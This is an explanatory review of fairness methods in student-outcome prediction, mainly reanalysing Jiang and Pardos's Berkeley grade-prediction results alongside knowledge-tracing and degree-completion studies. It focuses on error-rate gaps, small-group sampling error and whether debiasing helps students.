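*FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023) found similar problems in 45,079 experiments with several fairness methods on 14 datasets, none of them about students. With most methods, a higher strength setting reliably made the groups' predictions more alike. Adversarial debiasing was hard to control in this way, although Han and colleagues used gradient reversal to make it more stable. Its adversary took the model's predictions as input. LAFTR, a related method whose adversary uses the model's internal representation, as Berkeley's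 does, had the steadiest fairness results during training. The instability may therefore be less severe in Berkeley's design, although LAFTR differs from it in also having a loss for reconstructing the inputs.

*Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) again uses the census income data with gender as the protected attribute. Numbers after ± are standard deviations across runs.

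| | Ordinary network | Adversarial debiasing |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85.6% ± 0.3 | 81.6% ± 1.3 |
| Gap in positive predictions | 16.5 ± 0.9 points | 16.3 ± 7.5 points |
| Gap in TPR | 8.4 ± 3.2 points | 14.2 ± 8.6 points |

On average, adversarial debiasing lowered accuracy by 4 points and made the model no fairer. The gap in positive predictions varied about eight times as much between runs as it did with the ordinary network. A run one standard deviation below the average would have a gap of about 9 points, which looks like a success, while a run one standard deviation above it would have a gap of about 24. Liu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so they had less reason to tune this one well, though they did try ten strength settings. Zhang and colleagues had reduced the TPR gap to 1 point on the same data, but they reported only one model trained with the adversary and one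 without. Jiang and Pardos also report a single set of results for Berkeley and don't indicate how much retraining the network would change them.

### A dial between accuracy and equalized odds

Choosing α usually means training a new model for each value. Hinkenhuis, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Integrating Fairness and Explainability in a Multiple Instance Reinforcement Learning System*, tried to build one system with a setting that can be adjusted from 0, for the best predictions, to 1, for hiding students' demographics as well as possible. They used records from the Open University, a British distance-learning university, to predict whether students would pass a course (the positive outcome) or fail or drop out.

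The system represents each student by up to 39 items, such as assessment results, clicks on course pages and demographic facts. A selector picks 20 items, and a classifier combines them to predict the student's result. The adversary reads the classifier's last hidden layer and predicts gender, age, home area and previous education, but not race. Another network, called a hypernetwork, takes the dial setting and produces weights for the selector. In a second version, it also produces weights for the classifier.

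Hinkenhuis and colleagues tried four ways of combining the selected items. The table shows the equalized-odds gap between groups, in percentage points, as the parameter increases from 0 to 1.

| Way of combining items | No adversary or dial | Dial changes selection | Dial changes selection and classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10.6 | 13.2 → 16.3 | 17.0 → 17.3 |
| Maximum | 10.0 | 14.6 → 14.5 | 17.0 → 17.1 |
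| Attention | 16.8 | 13.4 → 13.6 | 17.1 → 17.5 |
| Rep the Set | 14.3 | 16.0 → 17.2 | 17.9 → 16.6 |

Turning the dial towards fairness made the gap slightly larger in six of the eight cases, but none of the changes was statistically significant. Predictive performance also hardly changed. The F1 score, which combines the share of predicted passes that are correct with the share of actual passes the model predicts, stayed between about 0.91 and 0.94 at every setting. F1 differed significantly between the two ends of the dial in only one of the eight cases, which could easily be chance with that many tests. The dial also changed the classifier in four tests, three of which used only one random starting point because of supercomputer maintenance.

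The selection of items didn't change as intended. In one version, the system selected gender for 57% of students with the dial at 0 and for 80% with the dial at 1. For age, the share rose from 63% to 93%. These are large increases where there should have been decreases, although Hinkenhuis and colleagues describe the changes in selection as slight and unsystematic.

They suggest that the accuracy signal may have overwhelmed the fairness signal, or that the fairness signal may have been too weak by the time it reached the hypernetwork. They also used the same learning rate for every part, which they now think was probably a mistake, since predicting demographics from a hidden layer is much easier than learning how to change another network's weights. The study didn't test an adversary of fixed strength, so we can't tell whether the adversary or the dial caused the problem. Their adversary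 also had the same mismatch as Berkeley's, because its input didn't include whether the student passed.

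## The strategies side by side on one university's grades

Jiang and Pardos tested five versions of Berkeley's network on the same fall 2019 grades. The baseline leaves race out, and each of the other four adds one strategy: weighting by graduation rate, weighting by group size, including race as an input, or adversarial debiasing.

All five models, including the race-blind baseline, use grade weights, so the comparison shows only what each strategy adds to grade weighting. Jiang and Pardos left out three strategies that had already done badly: training a separate model for each group, using several personal attributes at once, and using attributes in training but deleting them before prediction.

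### Five models, seven groups

All figures are percentages, and an "A" means A-minus or higher. Students who declined to state their race have no row of their own.

TPR, the share of A grades that the model predicted:

| | Race-blind | Graduation-rate weights | Group-size weights | Race as input | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 80.10 | 79.89 | 77.36 | 82.70 | 80.27 |
| Asian | 79.67 | 80.07 | 76.65 | 79.99 | 79.37 |
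| International | 78.16 | 78.27 | 75.49 | 79.10 | 77.91 |
| Chicano/Latino | 70.31 | 70.09 | 69.93 | 71.72 | 70.79 |
| African American | 72.46 | 71.96 | 68.51 | 71.17 | 72.26 |
| Native American | 78.34 | 77.71 | 74.52 | 80.89 | 77.07 |
| Pacific Islander | 72.58 | 72.58 | 79.03 | 70.97 | 72.58 |
| Overall, as printed | 78.39 | 79.82 | 79.46 | 79.53 | 78.42 |
| Range | 9.79 | 9.98 | 10.52 | 11.73 | 9.48 |

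TNR, the share of lower grades that the model predicted:

| | Race-blind | Graduation-rate weights | Group-size weights | Race as input | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 70.76 | 70.67 | 70.04 | 67.95 | 71.27 |
| Asian | 74.76 | 73.68 | 74.89 | 75.09 | 74.61 |
| International | 73.56 | 72.79 | 72.17 | 72.53 | 72.99 |
| Chicano/Latino | 81.01 | 80.92 | 78.27 | 79.84 | 80.03 |
| African American | 78.63 | 79.99 | 80.20 | 81.42 | 79.34 |
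| Native American | 77.62 | 79.02 | 76.22 | 78.32 | 77.62 |
| Pacific Islander | 80.23 | 79.07 | 81.40 | 80.23 | 79.07 |
| Overall, as printed | 74.91 | 73.89 | 73.69 | 74.21 | 74.75 |
| Range | 10.25 | 10.25 | 11.36 | 13.47 | 8.76 |

Accuracy, the share of all predictions that were right:

| | Race-blind | Graduation-rate weights | Group-size weights | Race as input | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
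| White | 76.50 | 76.33 | 74.54 | 77.01 | 76.80 |
| Asian | 77.55 | 77.31 | 75.89 | 77.88 | 77.31 |
| International | 76.25 | 75.99 | 74.11 | 76.36 | 75.86 |
| Chicano/Latino | 76.14 | 76.00 | 74.48 | 76.15 | 75.83 |
| African American | 76.04 | 76.62 | 75.29 | 77.11 | 76.37 |
| Native American | 78.00 | 78.33 | 75.33 | 79.67 | 77.33 |
| Pacific Islander | 77.03 | 76.35 | 80.41 | 76.35 | 76.35 |
| Overall, as printed | 76.86 | 76.82 | 76.93 | 77.19 | 76.81 |
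| Range | 1.96 | 2.34 | 6.30 | 3.52 | 1.50 |

The race-blind model fails to predict about 30 of every 100 As earned by Chicano/Latino students, compared with 20 of every 100 earned by White students. For lower grades the pattern reverses, and the model misses 29 of every 100 for White students and 19 for Chicano/Latino students. Accuracy is between 76% and 78% for every group, so it reflects almost none of this difference. None of the strategies comes close to removing the difference.

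### The authors' reading

The adversarial model has the smallest range and the smallest standard deviation across groups in all three tables, although its standard deviation on TPR is only slightly smaller than the others (3.80 points, against 3.90 for group-size weights and 4.02 for the baseline). Jiang and Pardos conclude that adversarial training combined with grade weights gave "by far the fairest results".

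Using race as an input gives the highest score in 12 of the 21 combinations of group and measure, while the adversarial model scores highest in only one (TNR for White students). But using race also produces the widest ranges for TPR and TNR, and a wider range than the baseline on all three measures. On their conference poster, Jiang and Pardos call it the most unfair strategy and also the most accurate overall.

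That verdict on race as an input holds up fairly well. Adding race yields only about 3 more correct predictions per 1,000, while the TNR range grows by more than 3 points. TPR also rises and TNR falls for White students, and the reverse happens for African American students, as expected from their base rates of 61% and 42%. Chicano/Latino students are an exception, because only 45% of their grades are As, yet their TPR rose by 1.4 points and their TNR fell by 1.2. The network must therefore have learned something from race besides each group's average.

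### A narrow win for the adversary

The phrase "by far the fairest" reasonably describes the adversarial model compared with the model that has race as an input, but it exaggerates the improvement over the race-blind baseline. Adversarial training cut the baseline's TPR range from 9.79 to 9.48 points, its TNR range from 10.25 to 8.76 and its accuracy range from 1.96 to 1.50. Jiang and Pardos give no confidence intervals for these figures. Even if the figures are exact, the adversarial model still underestimates 29 of every 100 As earned by Chicano/Latino students, compared with 20 of every 100 for White students.

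It also matters whether a range narrows through gains or losses. White and Chicano/Latino students set the TPR range in both models, and it narrowed because TPR rose by 0.5 points for Chicano/Latino students and by only 0.2 for White students. The TNR range narrowed by 1.5 points, but about two thirds of that came from a fall in TNR for Chicano/Latino students, who had the highest rate. The model now misses more of their lower grades, and the half-point rise in TNR for White students doesn't compensate Chicano/Latino students for that loss.

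The accuracy range narrowed only because the highest accuracy fell further than the lowest. Native American students had the highest accuracy under the baseline, 78.0%, and theirs fell to 77.3%. The lowest accuracy of any group also fell, from 76.0% to 75.8%. A smaller range alone doesn't show that any student got a better prediction. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this kind of narrowing levelling down, and argues that it gives the worse-off group no direct benefit. A university could still value equality for its own sake, or hope for a later indirect benefit, but it would need to say so.

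The range also doesn't always reflect the gap that matters most to a university. Adversarial debiasing slightly widened both gaps between White and African American students, from 7.6 to 8.0 points for TPR and from 7.9 to 8.1 for TNR. These changes are too small to mean much, but a university concerned mainly about its African American students would have no reason to call this model the fairest of the five.

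### How few grades the small groups have

Jiang and Pardos report only percentages, but for the smaller groups these are precise enough to work out the underlying counts. For Pacific Islanders, a TPR of 72.58% is 45 out of 62, 79.03% is 49 out of 62, and 70.97% is 44 out of 62. The TNRs similarly fit counts out of 86. Doubling all these counts would give the same percentages, but it is unlikely that every count would be even. The counts below are inferred in this way.

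| | A grades | Lower grades | Correct under the baseline | Most correct under any other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 1,013 | 1,399 | 1,834 | 1,860 (race as input) |
| Native American | 157 | 143 | 234 | 239 (race as input) |
| Pacific Islander | 62 | 86 | 114 | 119 (group-size weights) |

No strategy produced more than five additional correct predictions for Native Americans or Pacific Islanders. Jiang and Pardos call the rise in accuracy for Pacific Islanders, from 77.0% to 80.4%, "a noticeable improvement". The evidence for an improvement is strongest if the new model changed only five predictions and all five became correct. Even then, five coin tosses all land the same way one time in 16, which is more often than the one in 20 usually required to rule out chance. If the model changed more than five predictions and some became wrong, the evidence is weaker.

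Other student data has the same problem. McConvey and colleagues had 42 students in their "unknown gender" category, which included non-binary students and anyone whose gender was missing. One of the methods they tested raised that group's TPR from 66.7% to 72.2%. The percentages fit a group with 18 successful students, so the increase came from correctly predicting success for one more student.

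With 62 A grades, the sampling error on the Pacific Islander TPR is about 11 points either way, so the baseline's 72.6% is compatible with a true rate from about 61% to 84%. That range includes the TPR of every other group. The real uncertainty is probably larger. Berkeley students take a median of four courses a semester, so these 148 enrolments may come from only 40 or 50 students, and if the model mispredicts a student's grade in one course because of their record, it may well do the same in the next.

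The usual formula for such intervals is unreliable when counts are low. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) suggest using it only when a group and everyone outside it each have at least 30 predictions of both kinds. For smaller groups they use a Bayesian calculation, which starts by treating all possible rates as equally likely and then updates on the data. The baseline missed only 17 of the Pacific Islanders' As, so the TPR comparison falls below their threshold. With their method, the TPR interval is about 60% to 82%, so the choice of formula makes little difference here.

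Ferrara and colleagues also show that a group can be too small for any result to count as evidence. If a model gives 90% of people a poor prediction, every member of a group of fewer than 35 could get one without the difference being statistically significant.

One response is to count only the part of a gap that chance can't explain. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a measure that compares each group with everyone else, puts a confidence interval around the gap, and takes the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval. If the interval includes zero, the gap counts as zero. Under Berkeley's baseline, African American students and Pacific Islanders each have a TPR about 6 points below everyone else's. For African American students the interval runs from about 3 to 9 points, so the gap counts as about 3 points. For Pacific Islanders the interval includes zero, so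 the gap counts as zero. The model may still be unfair to Pacific Islanders, but one semester of their grades is too little data to tell.

African American students have enough grades for firmer conclusions. With race as an input, the network correctly predicted 39 more of their 1,399 lower grades than the baseline did. Both models were tested on the same grades, so the strength of this evidence depends on how many of their predictions differed. A net gain of 39 would be hard to attribute to chance unless the predictions differed on more than about 400 of these grades, which is unlikely. The adversarial model's net gain was 10, which would be equally convincing only if its predictions differed from the baseline's on fewer than about 26 grades. The predictions of two separately trained networks could easily differ more often than that. Jiang and Pardos could have counted these differences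 from their predictions, but they don't report them.

### What happens to the ranges without the smallest groups

The range gives a group with 148 grades the same standing as one with many thousands. Recalculating the ranges without the smallest groups shows how much this matters:

| Range, in points | Race-blind | Graduation-rate weights | Group-size weights | Race as input | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
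| TPR, all groups | 9.79 | 9.98 | 10.52 | 11.73 | 9.48 |
| TPR, no Pacific Islanders | 9.79 | 9.98 | 8.85 | 11.53 | 9.48 |
| TNR, all groups | 10.25 | 10.25 | 11.36 | 13.47 | 8.76 |
| TNR, no Pacific Islanders | 10.25 | 10.25 | 10.16 | 13.47 | 8.76 |
| Accuracy, all groups | 1.96 | 2.34 | 6.30 | 3.52 | 1.50 |
| Accuracy, no Pacific Islanders | 1.96 | 2.34 | 1.78 | 3.52 | 1.50 |
| Accuracy, no Pacific Islanders or Native Americans | 1.51 | 1.32 | 1.78 | 1.73 | 1.48 |

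Without Pacific Islanders, the accuracy range for group-size weighting drops from by far the widest to narrower than the baseline's, and its TPR range is the smallest of all the strategies. But it is not a good model for the remaining students, because its TPR is lower than the baseline's for all six groups. The TPR range is narrow because the highest rate fell more than the lowest, by 2.7 points compared with 1.8.

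Leaving out Native Americans as well puts all five accuracy ranges between 1.3 and 1.8 points, with graduation-rate weights giving a slightly smaller range than the rest. The adversary then has almost no advantage on accuracy. Its smaller TNR range remains after both changes, as do the wide TPR and TNR ranges with race as an input, so these are the findings about ranges that deserve some confidence.

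Dropping small groups is a useful check but a poor routine practice. As Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) point out in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, it removes people whom institutions may already overlook. They also explain that chance pushes some groups' measured rates up and others' down, which usually spreads them further apart than the true rates. This makes the range too large on average, especially when some groups are small. In their simulations, which divided 5,000 people equally into between 5 and 150 groups, every common measure of the differences between groups was too high, and the error grew with the number of groups. A university that splits one racial category into several could therefore see its range grow even though the model hasn't changed.

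If a model were right 77% of the time for every group at Berkeley, sampling error among Pacific Islanders and Native Americans alone would produce an accuracy range of about 4 points on average. Four of the five models have a smaller range than that. The data therefore give little reason to think that the accuracy of these four models differs between groups, so it makes little sense to rank them by their ranges.

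Lum and colleagues offer a correction for the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation:

corrected variance = measured variance − average of the groups' squared standard errors

With the recovered counts, this correction lowers the standard deviation of TPR from 4.0 to about 3.1 points for the baseline and from 3.8 to about 2.8 for the adversarial model. So the TPR differences between groups are real, and they remain nearly as large with the adversary. For accuracy, the corrected variance is negative for every model except the one with group-size weights, and Lum and colleagues treat negative values as zero.

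Confidence intervals would help, but bootstrapping, the most common way to make them, has the same flaw. It draws new samples at random from the test data and recalculates the measure each time, which adds a second layer of chance to the first. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups that all had a true accuracy of 80%. The usual 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance in accuracy between groups never included the true value of zero. After they corrected for both layers of chance, the intervals included zero more than 99% of the time.

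### Overall figures that do not add up

Group-size weighting has a printed overall accuracy of 76.93%, second only to race as an input. But its accuracy is below 76% for every listed group except Pacific Islanders, who are far too few to raise the average. Only the students who declined to state their race could account for the difference, and they make up just 5.55% of enrolments over the whole period. The model would have to predict at least 94% of their grades correctly, compared with about 75% for most others. The printed overall TPR, 79.46%, is also higher than that of any listed group.

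The results for graduation-rate weights have a separate problem. All five models use the same test set, so the percentage of As should be the same for each. But the overall TPR, TNR and accuracy for graduation-rate weights fit the accuracy formula only if 49% of grades were As, while the figures for the other four models all imply 56%.

The most likely explanation is that the overall figures were misprinted or copied from another run. The group rows are safer to use because the figures for the three smallest groups match whole numbers of grades in every model. These rows suggest that overall accuracy with group-size weights was about 75%, nearly 2 points below the baseline. Any overall figure is worth checking against the version in the conference proceedings before quoting it.

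### Training the same network again

Sampling error comes from which students happened to be in the test. The models also vary by chance, because training a neural network starts from random weights and goes through the data in random order. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained the same small network 50 times to predict income from census data. Its overall performance hardly changed between runs, but the gap in error rates between women and men changed a great deal. This variation remained when they added methods for reducing bias, including reweighting.

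The order of the training data caused nearly all of the variation in error gaps between runs. Over the course of training, the error gaps of runs that shared the same order but started from different weights had an average correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.04 for runs that shared the starting weights but not the order. Predictions were least stable for high-earning women, the smallest category in the data. The share whose prediction changed at least once late in training was almost twice as high as in any other category.

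Berkeley's network may be more or less steady than the one Ganesh and colleagues studied, since it is a different kind of network and they kept training theirs for 200 passes through the data after its accuracy had settled. But the advantages here are tiny. If retraining moved the White or Chicano/Latino TPR by even half a point, the adversarial model could lose its lead over the baseline on that measure. With only one result for each strategy, we can't tell whether a second run would rank them the same way.

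A university may be able to check this without 50 runs. Ganesh and colleagues found that the error gaps at different points late in a single run varied about as much as the gaps between separate runs. A university could save its model after each of the last passes through the data and calculate each group's error rates for every saved version. If the ranges for two strategies overlap heavily, the university has no good reason to prefer one for fairness.

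### Who gained and who lost

For the three smallest groups, the recovered counts show the net change in correct predictions compared with the baseline:

| | Graduation-rate weights | Group-size weights | Race as input | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American, A grades | −5 | −40 | −13 | −2 |
| African American, lower grades | +19 | +22 | +39 | +10 |
| Native American, A grades | −1 | −6 | +4 | −2 |
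| Native American, lower grades | +2 | −2 | +1 | 0 |
| Pacific Islander, A grades | 0 | +4 | −1 | 0 |
| Pacific Islander, lower grades | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |

Group-size weighting produced five more correct predictions for Pacific Islanders but large losses for other groups. TPR fell by about 3 points each for White, Asian and international students and by 4 points for African American students. TNR fell by 2.7 points for Chicano/Latino students. African American students gained 22 correct predictions of lower grades but lost 40 correct predictions of an A.

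Weighting by graduation rate did less harm. African American students benefited most: the model correctly predicted 19 more of their lower grades and 5 fewer of their As. If the university uses low predictions to offer tutoring, that is a good tradeoff. For Asian and international students, TNR fell by about 1 point, partly offset by a slight rise in TPR. Both rates fell slightly for Chicano/Latino students, the largest underrepresented group.

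With race as an input, the model correctly predicted 81.4% of African American students' lower grades, the highest share of any model, but 13 fewer of their As than the baseline. It would therefore serve these students better if used to offer tutoring than to allocate places in an advanced course. For white students, it correctly predicted 26 more of every 1,000 As than the baseline but missed 28 more of every 1,000 lower grades. It was slightly better than the baseline at predicting both As and lower grades for Asian and Native American students, though the improvement for Native American students amounted to only five grades.

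Adversarial debiasing changed the results least. For African American students, the model correctly predicted 10 more lower grades and 2 fewer As. For Chicano/Latino students, TPR rose by half a point and TNR fell by a full point. Both rates fell slightly for Asian and international students. White students were the only group for whom both rates rose.

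## Whether the ranking holds for other students and models

Nobody appears to have repeated the Berkeley comparison on another university's course grades. Researchers have tried some of the same strategies on related tasks, such as predicting a student's next answer or whether a student will finish a degree. None of these studies includes every Berkeley strategy, and only some compare students by race. They can still show whether reweighting or adversarial debiasing, which ranked first for fairness at Berkeley, narrows gaps between groups of students elsewhere.

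### Predicting a student's next answer

Dang and colleagues ran one of the largest tests. Their models did knowledge tracing, which means using a student's earlier answers to predict whether the next one will be correct. Learning software relies on these predictions to decide which skills a student should practise and when to stop. A wrong prediction usually leads to some badly chosen exercises rather than the loss of a place on a course.

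They trained four neural networks. DKT is an LSTM, like Berkeley's network. DKVMN keeps its estimates of what a student knows in a separate memory. SAKT and AKT use attention, which weighs each earlier answer by its relevance to the next question. AKT also learns how difficult each question is, while the other three use only the skill each question tests.

One dataset contains 15.9 million answers to maths questions from 118,971 pupils on the learning platform Eedi. For some pupils, it records eligibility for free school meals or related funding, a common indicator of poverty in Britain. The other contains 166,875 assessment results from 19,822 Open University students. Neither dataset records race. Dang and colleagues trained each network in three ways: in the ordinary way, with Kamiran and Calders' weights for each combination of group and outcome, and against an adversary.

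### ABROCA and its inflation by chance

Dang and colleagues judged the networks mainly by ABROCA, short for absolute between-ROC area. A ROC curve shows the TPR that a model achieves at every possible TNR as the cut-off moves. ABROCA is the area between two groups' curves:

ABROCA = average of |TPR of group 1 − TPR of group 2| over all true negative rates from 0 to 100%

An ABROCA of 0.02 means that if each group had its own cut-off, chosen so that the groups' TNRs matched, their TPRs would differ by 2 percentage points on average. Comparing the groups' AUCs can miss such differences because, if the ROC curves cross, one group's advantage at strict cut-offs offsets the other's at lenient ones.

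Taking absolute values prevents this cancellation, but chance differences in either direction then add to the total. *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (Borchers and Baker, 2024) simulated models that were equally good for two groups, so the true ABROCA was zero. The median measured value was 0.08 with 100 test cases, 0.04 with 500 and 0.03 with 1,000. With 100 cases, 95% of the simulated values fell in a range that started at 0.03, so a researcher could easily find bias that wasn't there. The inflation was worse when one group or one outcome was rare, as is common in student data, so an ABROCA for Berkeley's Pacific Islanders would be very noisy.

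No textbook formula corrects for this, because ABROCA follows no standard statistical distribution, according to *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025), which proposes a randomization test instead. The analyst repeatedly shuffles the group labels, recalculates ABROCA, and counts how often a shuffled value is at least as high as the real one. Dang and colleagues used 200 shuffles and kept each student's answers together, since answers from one student are related.

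ABROCA also does not measure whether a model scores one whole group too low, which matters to anyone who uses a single cut-off. If a model scored everyone in one group 10 points too low, the order of students within the group would stay the same, and so would its ROC curve and the ABROCA. But more of the group's successful students would fall below the shared cut-off. On Eedi, the ordinary networks had an ABROCA of about 0.02 between poorer pupils and the rest, but at a shared cut-off of 50%, the larger of the two error-rate gaps was about 9 points.

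### Weights and adversaries that changed almost nothing

The table gives ABROCA for two of the networks, with overall AUC in brackets. The Eedi rows compare pupils by poverty, and the Open University rows compare students by gender.

| | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eedi, DKT | 0.018 (0.765) | 0.018 (0.764) | 0.018 (0.759) |
| Eedi, AKT | 0.023 (0.807) | 0.023 (0.806) | 0.023 (0.800) |
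| Open University, DKT | 0.018 (0.840) | 0.018 (0.840) | 0.018 (0.838) |
| Open University, AKT | 0.019 (0.839) | 0.020 (0.838) | 0.004 (0.711) |

ABROCA changed by no more than 0.0015 in 15 of the 16 such comparisons across the four networks. Retraining an Open University network from a different random start could change it by 0.0034.

The exception was AKT with an adversary on the Open University data. Its AUC fell from 0.839 to 0.711. Its ABROCA fell too, but a model that predicts badly for everyone tends to have a low ABROCA, because both groups' ROC curves move towards the line for random guessing. The fall in ABROCA could also have been chance (p = 0.20). With the adversary at 0.3 of full strength, the same network kept its accuracy and had an ABROCA of 0.017. Dang and colleagues found no setting that gave a useful gain in fairness for a modest loss of accuracy.

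The check for a broken adversary was mostly reassuring. At full strength, the adversary's loss ended within 0.005 of the chance level. At a tenth of full strength, DKT's adversary reduced its loss to 0.666, below the chance level of 0.692, but AKT's stayed at chance. The check is therefore weakest for AKT, the one network that collapsed, and the collapse may have resulted more from a training failure than from enforcing fairness.

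Dang and colleagues suspect that the remaining gaps come from noisier answers or thinner data for some groups. If poorer pupils guess more often, for example, hiding poverty from the network won't make their guesses predictable. Reweighting can also raise or lower a whole group's scores, but ABROCA ignores such shifts. The paper gives TPR and TNR gaps at a fixed cut-off only for the ordinary networks, so its results don't show that the methods failed on equalized odds, the standard closest to the one Jiang and Pardos used.

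*Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing for Math Learners of Different Reading Ability* (Stinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) did check error rates after reweighting, for an older kind of knowledge tracing. It used two years of data from 8,549 pupils on the maths program MATHia, and compared pupils in roughly the bottom quarter for estimated reading ability with everyone else. The model has just four parameters for each skill: the chances that a pupil already knows it, learns it from one problem, guesses correctly without knowing it, and slips up despite knowing it.

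In the first year, weak readers got 68.7% of first answers right, while the model predicted 70.8%. Other pupils got 77.6% right, while the model predicted 75.2%. The model overestimated weak readers and underestimated the rest, as in the earlier example of groups X and Y. Because MATHia stops giving practice once it predicts mastery, weak readers may have moved on too soon.

Reweighting barely changed the average gap in error rates, which was 5.2 points before and 5.4 after. In the second year, no summary figure changed when rounded to three decimal places. This is partly because the weights are all fairly close to 1. Applied to the first-year figures, Kamiran and Calders' formula gives weak readers' correct answers a weight of 1.10 and their wrong answers 0.78, while other pupils' correct answers get 0.97 and their wrong answers 1.09. The weights also leave the overall share of correct answers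 unchanged, and without information about reading ability, the model still has to fit one set of parameters to everybody.

### How the model, the pass mark and the topic change the verdict

On Eedi, the most accurate network was also the most biased, as measured by ABROCA. AKT had an AUC of 0.807, about 4 points above the others, and an ABROCA of 0.023 for poorer pupils, compared with 0.018. The difference in ABROCA was statistically significant and hardly changed when Dang and colleagues retrained AKT and DKT from three random starts. When they removed the part of AKT that learns each question's difficulty, its AUC fell to 0.766 and its ABROCA to 0.018.

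Their conclusion that the extra accuracy did some harm to disadvantaged pupils is too strong. Overall AUC rose by about 4 points, while the AUC gap between poorer pupils and the rest widened by only half a point, from 1.8 to 2.3, so predictions for poorer pupils almost certainly improved too, though by slightly less. At the 50% cut-off, AKT's error-rate gap was no larger than the other networks'. A school that chose a less accurate network to get a smaller ABROCA would probably give everyone worse predictions.

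Whether the networks showed a significant gender gap also depended on which score counted as a success. The Open University's pass mark is 40, but about 96% of results reach it, which leaves few failures to study, so Dang and colleagues used 70 for their main results. At 70, all four networks showed a significant gender gap, with an ABROCA of 0.015 to 0.019. At 60, the gap was not significant for any of them. At 40, it was significant again and about twice as large as at 70, with an ABROCA of 0.032 to 0.039. The gap between students from deprived areas and others was significant at 40 but not at 70. Berkeley's results also depend on a single grade cutoff, at A-minus.

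Averages across topics hid larger gaps in some of them. For one Eedi skill, AKT's ABROCA for poorer pupils was 0.122, more than five times the overall figure. Dang and colleagues tested the gaps in 195 skills against chance and found 39 significant, though they regard that as an upper limit. Stinar and colleagues also found that gaps varied by skill. Weak readers' predicted mastery rate was less than 1 point below other pupils' in a geometry skill, but 26 points below in a skill on applying exponents. Reweighting closed neither gap. Berkeley's figures pool all its courses, so they could hide similar variation between, say, chemistry and history.

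### Finishing a degree

*Inside the Black Box* is closer to Berkeley in that it compares students by race. It predicts whether a student at a four-year college will earn a bachelor's degree within eight years of the expected end of high school. The data come from a national survey of US students who were in tenth grade in 2002, and the 27 inputs include family background, high school grades and facts about the school. The researchers trained four kinds of model on 80% of the students, tested them on the rest, and averaged the results over 30 random splits.

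The random forest wrongly predicted failure for 12% of White, 6% of Asian, 21% of Hispanic and 19% of Black graduates. The table converts these and the matching figures for non-graduates into the rates used for Berkeley, with a degree as the positive outcome.

| | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|
| White | 88% | 35% |
| Asian | 94% | 27% |
| Hispanic | 79% | 72% |
| Black | 81% | 67% |

As at Berkeley, the TPR is lower and the TNR is higher for Black and Hispanic students, but the TNR gap is far wider. Among students who did not finish, the model missed almost two thirds of White students but only about three in ten Hispanic students.

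The researchers describe their models as less accurate for Black and Hispanic students, but this is true only for those who graduated. Combining the accuracy rates for graduates and non-graduates with each group's graduation rate gives an overall accuracy of roughly 73% to 76% for all four groups, with White students lowest. A college that used the predictions to offer support would miss a larger share of struggling White and Asian students than of struggling Black and Hispanic students. The researchers make a similar point, but warn that directing support this way could also feed the belief that minority students are less able.

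They then tried four remedies. One of them, reweighting each combination of race and outcome, did little to reduce the random forest's bias. They infer that a shortage of successful minority students in the training data was not a key source of the bias, but the type of model may also explain the result. Reweighting worked better with logistic regression and support vector machines than with decision trees and random forests. Tree-based models can fit their training data very closely, which weakens the effect of weights, as it does in large neural networks.

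Another remedy, the disparate impact remover, adjusts the other inputs so that their distributions overlap across racial groups. It helped Black students in particular. The most effective remedy, exponentiated gradient reduction, builds a fairness constraint into training. It also reweights the examples, but does so repeatedly in response to the gaps that remain. It narrowed the gaps on all the fairness measures, more for Hispanic students than for Black students, and lowered accuracy by only 1 or 2 points. Co-author Hadis Anahideh told AERA that no single approach fully eliminated the disparities.

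All these methods required the researchers to merge the races into two groups, with White and Asian students in one and everyone else in the other. Equalizing the merged groups can leave large gaps within them, which may partly explain the uneven results. The study did not include adversarial debiasing.

The meta fair classifier reportedly raised accuracy by 10 to 17 points while also making error rates more equal, but this result needs caution. A fairness constraint limits which models training can choose, so it cannot improve the best possible fit to the training data. It might raise accuracy slightly on new students by preventing overfitting, but four very different algorithms had all reached about 77% with the same inputs. A jump to around 90% seems more likely to come from a difference in how the researchers prepared or scored the data, or from information about the outcome leaking into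 the model. The paper does not explain the jump, and until someone reproduces it, the method's fairness results are doubtful too.

### Narrower gaps with worse predictions

McConvey and colleagues tested six methods that adjust a trained model's predictions, using 168,550 student records from an Ontario college. The task was again to predict whether students would finish their programme. The table shows how two of the methods changed the error rates for women and men.

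| | TPR, women | TPR, men | TNR, women | TNR, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 96.6% | 93.1% | 43.9% | 59.4% |
| Modification with bias scores | 99.8% | 99.5% | 16.3% | 26.6% |
| Equal share of good predictions | 59.3% | 63.5% | 87.9% | 88.2% |

Modification with bias scores changes the predictions estimated to be most affected by bias. It cut the TPR gap from 3.5 points to 0.3 and the TNR gap from 15.5 to 10.3, so both halves of equalized odds improved. But it did this by predicting success for nearly everyone, so of every 100 women who would not finish, the college would have missed 84 instead of 56.

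The other method in the table sets a cut-off for each group so that about half its members get a good prediction. It found nearly nine in ten struggling students, but also flagged about four in ten of those who went on to succeed. Advisers at the college could handle perhaps 8% to 25% of students, so a list of half of them would be too long to use. McConvey and colleagues call the general problem "fairness theatre", where the figures on a dashboard converge while students' experience stays the same or gets worse.

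Stinar and Bosch (2022), in *Algorithmic unfairness mitigation in student models*, found a stronger version of the same pattern with Texas school tests. They tried four methods on three models that predicted whether pupils would pass, and fairness improved by 22% on average. But the untreated models had AUCs of only 0.58 to 0.62, and treatment lowered them to between 0.38 and 0.53. Reweighting reduced the random forest's average gap in true and false positive rates from 64 points to 12, but with an AUC of 0.52 the model was barely better than chance at separating passes from failures. With logistic regression, the same weights increased the gap from 12 points to 29.

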